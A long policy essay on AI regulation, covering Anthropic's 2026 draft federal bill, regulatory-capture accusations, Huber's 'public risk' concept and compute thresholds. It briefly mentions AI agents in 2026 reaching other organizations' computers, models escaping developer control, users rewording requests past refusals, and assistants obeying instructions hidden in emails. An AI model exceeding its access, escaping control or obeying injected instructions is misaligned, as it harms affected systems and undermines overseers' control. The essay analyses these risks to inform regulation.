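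By August 2026 Sacks was criticising a more specific proposal, which Amodei and Hassabis supported. People called it a "FINRA for AI", after the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Sacks argued that it would really be a new government regulator that tested and approved models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would make the US lose the race with China and become "pure regulatory capture". His objection to approval before release is much stronger than his objection to SB 53, because waiting for approval could hurt new companies most.

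### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI, too, was asking for mandatory national safety rules.

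Sacks said the companies were trying to form a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding among themselves, although they argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. But companies are usually allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their competitors. Amodei's plan is therefore legally safest if the government sets the pace.

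A government can also run a cartel better than its members can, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for the airlines. Whether a pacing law would do this for the leading AI companies depends on which developers it slows. A law that stopped only the most capable developers from using a new model to build the next one would give a start-up two years behind them more time to catch up. But if every developer had to wait for an official's permission, the leaders would keep their lead and face fewer competitors.

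The plan also gives evaluators a lot of power, which led critics to question the independence of METR, the nonprofit that was working inside Anthropic at the time. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, claims more generally that outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but tied to it through money, friendships, marriages and the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work. On this view, mandatory auditing would put people close to Anthropic in charge of its rivals.

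Such ties are a good reason to require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and to keep people with close personal connections off the relevant reviews, but they don't show that an evaluator has changed a finding. The safety movement also hasn't reliably served Anthropic's interests, since many of its best-known members attacked the company's draft bill within days of it becoming public. Anthropic's right to censor METR's report is a more concrete problem, and an evaluator with no personal ties to the company would have faced it too.

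### The draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. People who suspected regulatory capture could compare the company's public statements with the text its lobbyists were using.

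The draft would have required frontier developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework's rules applied only to companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

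Sacks objected to the first part of this test. The draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and on October 17 he wrote that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He put today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that a start-up that adapts an open model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

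Sacks's start-up would be exempt if the bill keeps the financial limits in the June framework. With $20 million in revenue and a $30 million research budget, it would fall far below both limits, however large the model it adapted. If the bill drops them, he has found the best evidence yet that Anthropic's rules would burden small competitors. Either way, a higher number would restrain the leading developers just as much as the low one, and Anthropic could remove the suspicion by raising it.

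Under Anthropic's draft bill, companies would have hired their own evaluators. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that evaluators would have had to register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours about an imminent risk of the kinds the bill named, and that companies could have paid them directly if the payment didn't depend on the result. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft contained no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could have certified themselves.

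To stop a model, Commerce would have had to show a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger also had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that enabled fraud on any scale would not have qualified. Hashim adds that the judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

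Under the bill, no other federal agency could have suspended a model. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Another clause seemed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. This mattered in practice because eight states were already suing OpenAI and asking for an order to stop it from testing more advanced models without adequate safeguards.

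### Too weak or "pretty reasonable"?

In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, said the draft didn't meet this condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. He also asked how anyone could watch that summer's incidents with AI agents and still think a plan from June was enough.

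The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, had warned that companies would use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade some transparency for the removal of state laws, and he thought Anthropic was now offering that trade. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that he had been "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the bill, and concluded that it would reduce the country's protection against catastrophe.

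Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, was kinder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for doing more than other frontier developers had. He liked its requirement that evaluators work at a company continuously and its rules on what they could see. But he thought it provided weaker emergency powers than the FRONTIER Act and gave an agency less room to write rules later. He also thought that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. He and Calvin disagreed mainly because Bullock compared the bill with what other companies had offered, while Calvin compared it with the protection that state law and the courts already provided.

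Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered over the following days. Mowshowitz reproduces his reply and objects to it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said the company wanted preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and would rewrite the language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and requiring developers to be able to shut a model down.

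Cimino said that the power to block models needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did. He compared the procedure to urgent action against workplace hazards. Mowshowitz objected that a workplace accident is nothing like a permanent loss of control over AI, and that even the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

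Cimino also defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by saying that Anthropic had taken them from California law. This is true but somewhat misleading, because SB 53 uses those figures to describe the risks a developer must plan for, while the draft used them as a condition for stopping a model and added that the harm must be imminent. High figures have more serious consequences in the draft, where they could leave officials without the authority to prevent a danger they can see, than in SB 53, where they leave some risks out of a planning document.

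He had a better answer to the complaint that Anthropic had ignored the events of the summer. The draft bill let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and it required developers to report models that broke containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz accepted that the court power was a big improvement, though he still considered the bill weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

### After the midterms

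The Democrats' victory on November 3 made a federal law removing state rules much less likely. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the share sale raised $81 billion and made nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees millionaires. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles differ a great deal from the October draft.

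| Issue | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Registered with Commerce, but with no licence | Government staff, or organizations the government licenses |
| Stopping a model | By court order, for an imminent risk above the stated figures | By an agency, if a model is too capable for its safeguards |
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stricter state rules allowed in many areas |
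| Using a new model to build the next | No waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |

*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, Japan, 2026) summarizes all five of the principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a careless company would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had followed every safety rule.

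Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Smaller research projects continued. One commenter quoted by Hot Air thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. Amodei said that no security incident was behind the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, which a missed deadline alone wouldn't require.

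Anthropic is also trying a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days. If a developer finishes a new leading model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research on its successor for about 8 percent of that time, and a 90-day wait for about half. Anthropic is thus giving up much less than it asks Congress to impose. Amodei could reply that a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would hold back its rivals too. That is true, but a company that mainly wanted to hold back its rivals would make the same argument.

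Amodei wants the US government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. These restrictions have the clearest commercial benefit for Anthropic of anything he proposes, because they would weaken competitors that the pacing rules don't cover. Hot Air notes that a recent open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese open models can be up to 30 times cheaper.

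*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's essay outside Anthropic as "chilly". Representative Greg Casar answered that laws were better than blog posts and promoted the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders had proposed (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*). *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated his objection to the 10^25 threshold on the day the essay appeared. Amodei had written that Anthropic never intended to burden small companies and that the rules it supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", and Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were pushing for.

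Amodei calls his principles an early outline, so they don't yet settle which legislative text Anthropic will support. The company could also disown its chief executive's essay more easily than a bill it had backed.

### What each motive predicts

Outsiders cannot observe Amodei's or Altman's motives directly, but different motives should lead to different behaviour. There are four common explanations for why AI companies ask for regulation, and more than one may apply to the same company.

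| Motive | What a company with this motive would do |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Support strict rules even when they cost it more than its rivals, and ask for more as the evidence of danger grows |
| Barriers to entry | Seek duties that also fall on small companies, or a licence that newcomers would struggle to get |
| One federal rule | Support preemption consistently, and accept a strong federal law in exchange |
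| Protection from stricter law | Propose a mild law when a harsher one is near, and limit what officials, states and courts can do |

There is little evidence that AI companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. The compute threshold in the October draft fits that motive, but the financial limits in the June framework do not. Anthropic also did not require licences for evaluators, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to raise its rivals' costs, because leaving licences out makes audits cheaper for everyone. A waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than most companies, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR.

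OpenAI's record fits a preference for one federal rule fairly well. It opposed SB 1047, declined to support SB 53 and then called for national rules. Anthropic's record fits less well. A company that cared mostly about uniformity would have liked the ten-year ban on state laws, which Amodei opposed, and would not now accept a federal minimum that lets states add their own rules.

The October draft makes the most sense as protection from stricter law. It would have limited state courts, Commerce and every other federal agency, just as public anger about AI was making harsher laws more likely. Anthropic also had particular reasons to fear the executive branch. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive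 branch that could make it stop at a moment's notice. Bullock was more sympathetic, suggesting that even people who took safety seriously might want to give less emergency power to a president who could abuse it.

A company can have a legitimate interest in protection from arbitrary government, but the clauses that offered this protection would also have shielded a reckless developer from a responsible government. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, and a court had then been unable to stop a dangerous model, the draft would have been a good example of capture that makes rules too weak. Congress didn't pass it, and Anthropic promised changes within days, so for now the draft is evidence of what the company was prepared to accept.

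Sincere concern is harder to test, because people who believe in a danger can still dislike losing money. The best evidence for it is that Anthropic supported SB 53 when no other large developer would. The November principles also fit sincere concern, since they are much stricter than the draft and would bind Anthropic first. But the Democrats had won by then, and Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they were expected to change the direction of AI law. A company that only wanted influence over an unavoidable law would also have offered stricter terms after the election. Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be more informative, particularly if a bill contains licensed evaluators and a federal minimum but also a clause that would cost the company a lot of money.

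### The accusers

The people who make the accusation also have interests, though they may still be right about licensing. When LeCun accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of capture, he worked for Meta. Meta's strategy was to give its models away, so it had the most to lose from limits on doing so. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the start-ups it invests in grow quickly, and Ng and Sacks also invest in start-ups.

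Someone who opposes AI safety laws because they hurt small companies should be willing to support, or at least tolerate, a law that exempts small companies. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or costly modifications of them, and SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 and criticized SB 53. It argued that rules on how developers build models would still hurt start-ups, for example by making open models scarcer. That could happen, but the same argument applies to almost any rule for frontier developers, so it is hard to see what exemption would satisfy the firm.

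Sacks wrote in October that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Congress could meet that condition by setting the threshold at 10^27 FLOP and exempting companies below a certain revenue. That would resolve his complaint about start-ups, but he could still object that testing models before release would slow America down and let China win, because that objection applies just as much to a law that covers only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

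## What makes an AI system a public risk?

A law that covered only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still need a reason to treat their models differently from other software. The concept of "public risk", which the lawyer Peter Huber introduced in 1985, might provide a better reason than the companies' size.

### Huber's definition

Huber used "public risks" to mean threats to human health or safety that come from central or mass production, reach many people, and lie "largely outside the individual risk bearer's direct understanding and control". *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (Gillette and Krier, 1990) contrasts them with private risks, which come from nature or from things people make in small units. The effects of private risks are mostly local, and a person can more or less control them. In this sense, a wood stove is a private risk and a nuclear power plant is a public one.

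Central production matters because a mistake in a model repeats in every copy, though a regulator can also have it corrected in one place. If a model gives bad medical advice, every clinic that uses it may get the same bad advice on the same day. For a model to be a public risk, the danger has to reach many people, even if few people use the model. A model that only its developer can run could still be a public risk if it broke into other people's computers.

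Understanding and control here mean that the people who might get hurt can understand and control the risk. The owner of a wood stove can see the fire and put it out, but a hospital patient can't inspect the AI models that criminals might use against the hospital and has no say over who gets them.

Huber admitted that risks lie on a continuum, and even his followers disagree about which risks are public and which are private. Gillette and Krier count cars as private risks, because drivers have some control over them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, who applied the concept to AI, calls cars "one of the twentieth century's great sources of public risk". Both descriptions make sense, since a driver can slow down but can't find a manufacturing defect in the brakes.

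In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer thought it almost certain that AI would create many public risks. His slides, *Public Risk Management for A.I* (2017), define a public risk as something that could harm many people who have no way of stopping it. Huber's definition required the danger to be both centrally produced and widely distributed, but the slides require only one of the two. The looser definition would cover thousands of hobbyists who each adapt an open model at home.

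### Hidden work and unexpected behaviour

Most twentieth-century public risks needed a factory or a power station, so regulators could easily find out who was producing them and where. Scherer expected AI to be harder to find. People can develop it discreetly, without much visible equipment. Different people may build separate components years apart without knowing how anyone will combine them, and the contributors to a single component may live far apart. By April 2015, for example, users had made more than 18,000 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Nine people in at least four countries made 19 of those changes on a single day.

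AI systems can also be opaque. The buyer of an AI system may not be able to see its code or detect a flaw in its design. By contrast, mechanics understand how the 30,000 or so parts of a car work together.

Frontier developers have been much easier to find than Scherer feared, since few organizations can afford to train a leading model. He did acknowledge that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build the strongest systems, and he noted that Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014. His worry about hidden development now applies mostly to people who adapt open models.

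His concern about foreseeability has held up better. He described C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer and found that the tissue around a tumor predicted a patient's outlook better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Companies want AI to find answers that people would miss, so they deliberately build systems whose particular actions they can't predict. If a system also keeps learning after its sale, a court might decide that its later experience, rather than the designer's work, caused the harm, possibly leaving the victim without compensation.

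Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which nobody can. The incidents of 2026, in which agents reached other organizations' computers, were at most losses of local control. Even a general loss would do little harm if the system's goals matched the public's, but he thought this would be difficult to ensure. He quoted a textbook example of an AI system that has the goal of minimizing human suffering and concludes that it should end the human race.

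### Who pays for the harm?

Danger alone doesn't justify government intervention. Gillette and Krier point out that a market can deal with some risks on its own. Customers who know a product is dangerous may buy a safer one, and workers who know a job is dangerous may ask for more pay. A company has to respond because it needs the business or labor of the people it endangers.

An AI developer has much less reason to respond to harm that falls on people outside the transaction than to harm that falls on its customers. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. If a business buys an AI agent and the agent damages a stranger's computers, the stranger had no chance to refuse the deal or negotiate a price.

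Customers may not protect themselves either if the harm is unlikely, slow to appear or spread thinly across many people. Gillette and Krier give the example of a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in ten years. The expected loss is $1 million, but a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would value it at only $385,000 today, or $150,000 if the loss were 20 years away. The responsible manager may have left by then, and few managers are promoted for preventing an accident.

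Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent yearly risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million a year to remove the risk, although removing it would be worth $2 billion a year to society as a whole.

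A developer worth $1 trillion would face the full $200 billion. A small company with a dangerous model therefore needs regulation more than a rich one does by this test. This strengthens the objection to exempting companies based on revenue alone.

Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm to its source. An attacker may hide which model he used, or use several. Scherer adds that a system can contain code from many people who never met, and that a court may find it unfair to blame someone who wrote a component years earlier for another purpose. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, is not surprised that American and European lawmakers have turned to risk regulation, because AI's harms fit poorly with traditional liability.

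Still, a public risk doesn't automatically need a new agency. In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, Huber proposed leaving private risks to the courts and public ones to expert agencies. He thought judges and juries paid too much attention to the injured plaintiff and too little to the people a new technology had made safer. Gillette and Krier replied that his side had not shown that agencies would do better. But they accepted that regulation might be better where a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, which is the case that matters most for a catastrophe.

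### Three problems with frontier models

Scherer wrote about AI in general. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. They limited the term "frontier AI" to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do.

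Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training compute, but specific skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without sudden jumps, developers can miss dangerous capabilities because they can't test a general-purpose model on every possible task. Users also find new abilities after release by giving the model tools, training it on specialist data, or just telling it to reason step by step.

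Developers also find it hard to prevent misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals. An AI assistant may also follow instructions that someone has hidden in an email it reads. Often the request itself looks harmless. A propagandist producing disinformation may ask for the same kind of persuasive text that companies write routinely, and the developer can't distinguish the two uses while building the model.

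The third problem is that capabilities spread quickly. Running a copy of a model costs far less than training it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them publicly in violation of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others commonly match its results within one or two years, and a thief could steal the weights before the model is released.

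These problems make each other worse. If a developer misses a dangerous capability and the model spreads, criminals may discover the capability when nobody can recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular industries would not cover all of the danger. A health regulator can supervise how hospitals use AI, but it has no power over people who use AI to attack hospitals.

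The paper uses these problems to argue for rules throughout a model's life, possibly including a licence. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so readers who worry about capture have reason to examine that recommendation closely. The examples of rapid spread are public and easy to check, but some of the copied models were harmless or useful, so the examples show only that capabilities spread.

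The definition also leaves out some dangerous systems. Researchers used a specialized drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate such a program with more targeted laws, because its developer's intention is much easier to establish.

### Dangerous compared with what?

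Two years before he defined public risk, Huber complained in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that American law judged new risks far more harshly than old ones. For familiar hazards, an agency usually sets standards and has to prove that something is dangerous. For new ones, it often screens products before they go on sale, and the company has to prove that they are safe. So if nobody has proved a product either safe or dangerous, it stays on the market if it is old and off it if it is new.

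One standard for cotton dust, a familiar danger, still allowed 15 percent of textile workers to develop a lung disease because stricter limits would have cost the industry too much. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration banned plastic drink bottles that leaked traces of a carcinogen. The agency had no legal power to consider the tens of thousands of injuries that exploding glass bottles caused each year.

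Huber's explanation was political. People complain when a law takes away something they already use, but they don't miss a product that never reached them. He also saw that screening favors products with large sales. A pesticide that costs $20 million to test won't reach the market if it would earn only $19 million, however safe it is.

He argued that most new products replace something else, so a regulator should ask whether they are safer than what they replace. By that standard, an AI system that misses some tumors might still belong in hospitals if doctors miss more. But his advice works less well for a model that lets people do something they couldn't do before, since it doesn't replace an older product.

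In AI policy, marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what existing tools allow. Suppose that 1,000 groups try to break into hospital computers each year and 2 percent succeed, causing 20 break-ins. If a new model raises the success rate to 3 percent, there will be 30 break-ins, but the marginal risk is only the additional 10. If the model also makes attacks so easy that 2,000 groups try, the total rises to 60 and the marginal risk to 40. But if hospitals use the model to fix their software first, and the success rate among the original 1,000 groups falls to 1.5 percent, the model prevents five break-ins a year.

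The randomized trial in biology attempted to measure this added danger. Without such a comparison, a frightening answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of added danger, because the same information may be in a library.

The result also depends on what regulators compare the model with. If they compare each new model with the one before it, they may approve a long series of small increases in risk. If attackers' success rate rises by a tenth with each release, it will be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, though the developer could truthfully call the marginal risk small each time. Regulators therefore also need a fixed comparison, such as what attackers could do in a given year without AI.

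### Does a public risk have to be a catastrophe?

Some people would limit special AI rules to risks of mass casualties and loss of control. Others would include diffuse harms, which affect many people slightly or a scattered few seriously. These include discrimination, emotional dependence on chatbots, and "deskilling", in which people lose abilities they stop practising because AI does the work.

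People who prefer the narrow scope can still take other harms seriously. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to address the risks of existing systems urgently, but through other laws. Their own proposal covered dangers more severe and larger in scale than current software can cause. An existing regulator can investigate discrimination by a hiring program because it happens in a known setting, but a model that helps strangers make a biological weapon isn't tied to one.

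Irreversibility is another reason to treat catastrophes separately. Society can learn from a harmful product and improve the next one, but Gillette and Krier note that this learning is nearly useless if the first failure causes permanent damage. A narrow scope also limits an agency's power and the number of companies that have to deal with it. Huber warned that risk agencies would achieve too little if asked to solve every social problem at once.

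The case for a wider scope starts with how many people use AI. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) cite estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, and review studies that connect heavy reliance on it with cognitive decline and addiction. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on cognitive and mental health. Of the conference papers they examined, two dealt with addiction and none with deskilling.

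Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Companies work on the risks that existing law covers, and have little financial reason to help people use their products less. Violent images are also easier to detect than a slow loss of judgment, so researchers who need publishable results study those instead. Academics may be following the industry's priorities too, though Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that this explanation relies heavily on their own perception. A keyword search would also miss work that psychologists publish elsewhere, and a shortage of papers is weak evidence of how common the harm is. Discrimination and false information, which are also diffuse harms, were the main safety topics in AI research.

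A comparison with invented numbers shows why the two sides disagree. If a chatbot seriously harms one in 1,000 of its 50 million users each year, it harms 50,000 people a year. If an AI-assisted attack that would harm 10 million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, it harms 10,000 people a year on average. Someone who counts only average harm should worry more about the chatbot. Huber would probably have agreed, because he rejected the idea that rare catastrophes need different criteria from common hazards. But regulators can study the chatbot's victims and change the rules the next year, while the attack may happen before there are any cases to learn from.

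Huber's definition doesn't require a catastrophe. A product that slowly damages the health of millions can meet it, so the narrow side is describing catastrophic risk, which is one kind of public risk. Discrimination fits the definition less well. A rejected job applicant may neither understand nor control the hiring program, but discrimination threatens health or safety only in some cases, such as when a program gives some patients worse care. Whether one law should cover every kind of public risk is a practical question, and a law for frontier models is poorly suited to preventing dependence on a chatbot that needs very little training compute. Scherer thought elected legislatures should decide how much public risk is acceptable, because experts can estimate a danger but can't settle how much of it people should tolerate.

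### Three systems

A system can be a public risk by one criterion and not by another. The table applies the criteria to a spam filter, a companion chatbot (a program that acts as a friend or partner) with millions of users, and a frontier model that can find flaws in software.

| Criterion | Spam filter | Companion chatbot | Model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced threat to health or safety | Hardly | Yes, if it causes dependence or distress | Yes |
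| Outside the victims' understanding and control | Partly | Partly, since users can stop | Yes |
| Harm to people outside the transaction | Little | Some, but mostly to users | Yes |
| Too large or hard to trace for liability | No | Hard to trace | Both, in a serious attack |
| Unexpected capabilities | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
| Misuse hard to prevent | No | Ordinary use is the main concern | Yes |
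| Rapid spread | Yes, but harmless | Yes | Yes, if the weights become public |
| Marginal risk | Probably below zero | Unknown | Depends on who gets it first |

An AI system can be popular and hard to understand without being a public risk. Millions of people depend on spam filters they couldn't explain. A filter may occasionally hide an important message, but the user can look in the spam folder, and without a filter more people would see fraudulent emails. Scherer saw no need to regulate harmless programs such as chess engines, even though they fit many definitions of AI.

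The criteria give the most conflicting results for the companion chatbot. Anderljung and colleagues' three problems hardly apply, because the chatbot might do harm while working as its developer intended. The economic test is also less clear than for a cyberattack, since most of the people at risk are customers who chose the product. But they may not know the risk when they start, and those who become dependent can't easily choose to stop. Liability is also hard to establish, because a lonely person may have been getting worse before the first conversation. Marginal risk depends on what the chatbot replaces, which might be dinner with friends for one user and an evening alone for another. A regulator would need evidence about both kinds of user to judge whether the product does more harm than good.

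The frontier model meets almost every criterion, but its marginal risk could still be negative. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that finding software flaws automatically might help defenders more than attackers if defenders could find and fix them faster. The model could therefore reduce the danger if its developer first gave it to the companies that maintain important software, but could increase the danger if everyone got it at the same time. Early access for defenders isn't enough if fixes are installed slowly. A software company might fix a flaw within a week, but a hospital that takes six months to install the fix would be exposed for most of that time if criminals got the model after a month.

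## Which thresholds decide who and what is regulated?

A company needs to know whether a law applies to its model before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The criteria for a public risk don't help much here, because many depend on what the finished model can do and who gets access to it. Legislators therefore rely on thresholds, measurable levels above which a legal duty or power applies.

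Governments and companies mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They agree less about where that category begins. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that governments require similar things, such as a published safety plan, but differ on what to regulate.

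A threshold can be based on training compute, tested capabilities, the size of a possible harm, the developer's revenue or spending, or the setting in which people use a system. The table gives the figures in the main laws and bills. The SB 53 figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text; the RAISE Act figures come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; and the SB 1047 figures come from Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

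| Law or bill | Training compute | Developer's size | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing at least $100 million | No figure | Mass casualties, or more than $500 million in damage |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
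| New York RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | "Catastrophic risk", much as in California |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Commerce Department would decide | Commerce Department would decide | "Significant risks", with no figure |

### Training compute

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed would take about a year to do that much arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates the cost of the computing at about $7 million, and at $70 million for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

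They defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Evading a threshold is hard, since using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model. And because compute costs money, a threshold mostly spares small companies.

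Compute is only a rough guide to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its data, which usually makes it more capable, which usually makes it riskier, but each step can have exceptions. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and regulators would use the test results to decide which safeguards it needs.

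The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute is good enough even for this. She wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Small models were also overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Developers were improving models through better data, better training methods and "inference compute", the computation a model uses while it answers. She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

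Heim and Koessler replied that her essay lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for. Her examples also compare newer small models with older large ones, so they show that a threshold goes out of date, but not that a small model can match the best large model of its own time. Her criticism about the missing justification is harder to answer, and Heim and Koessler themselves call the risk at any given amount of compute highly uncertain.

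In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which is a better example for Hooker's side. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

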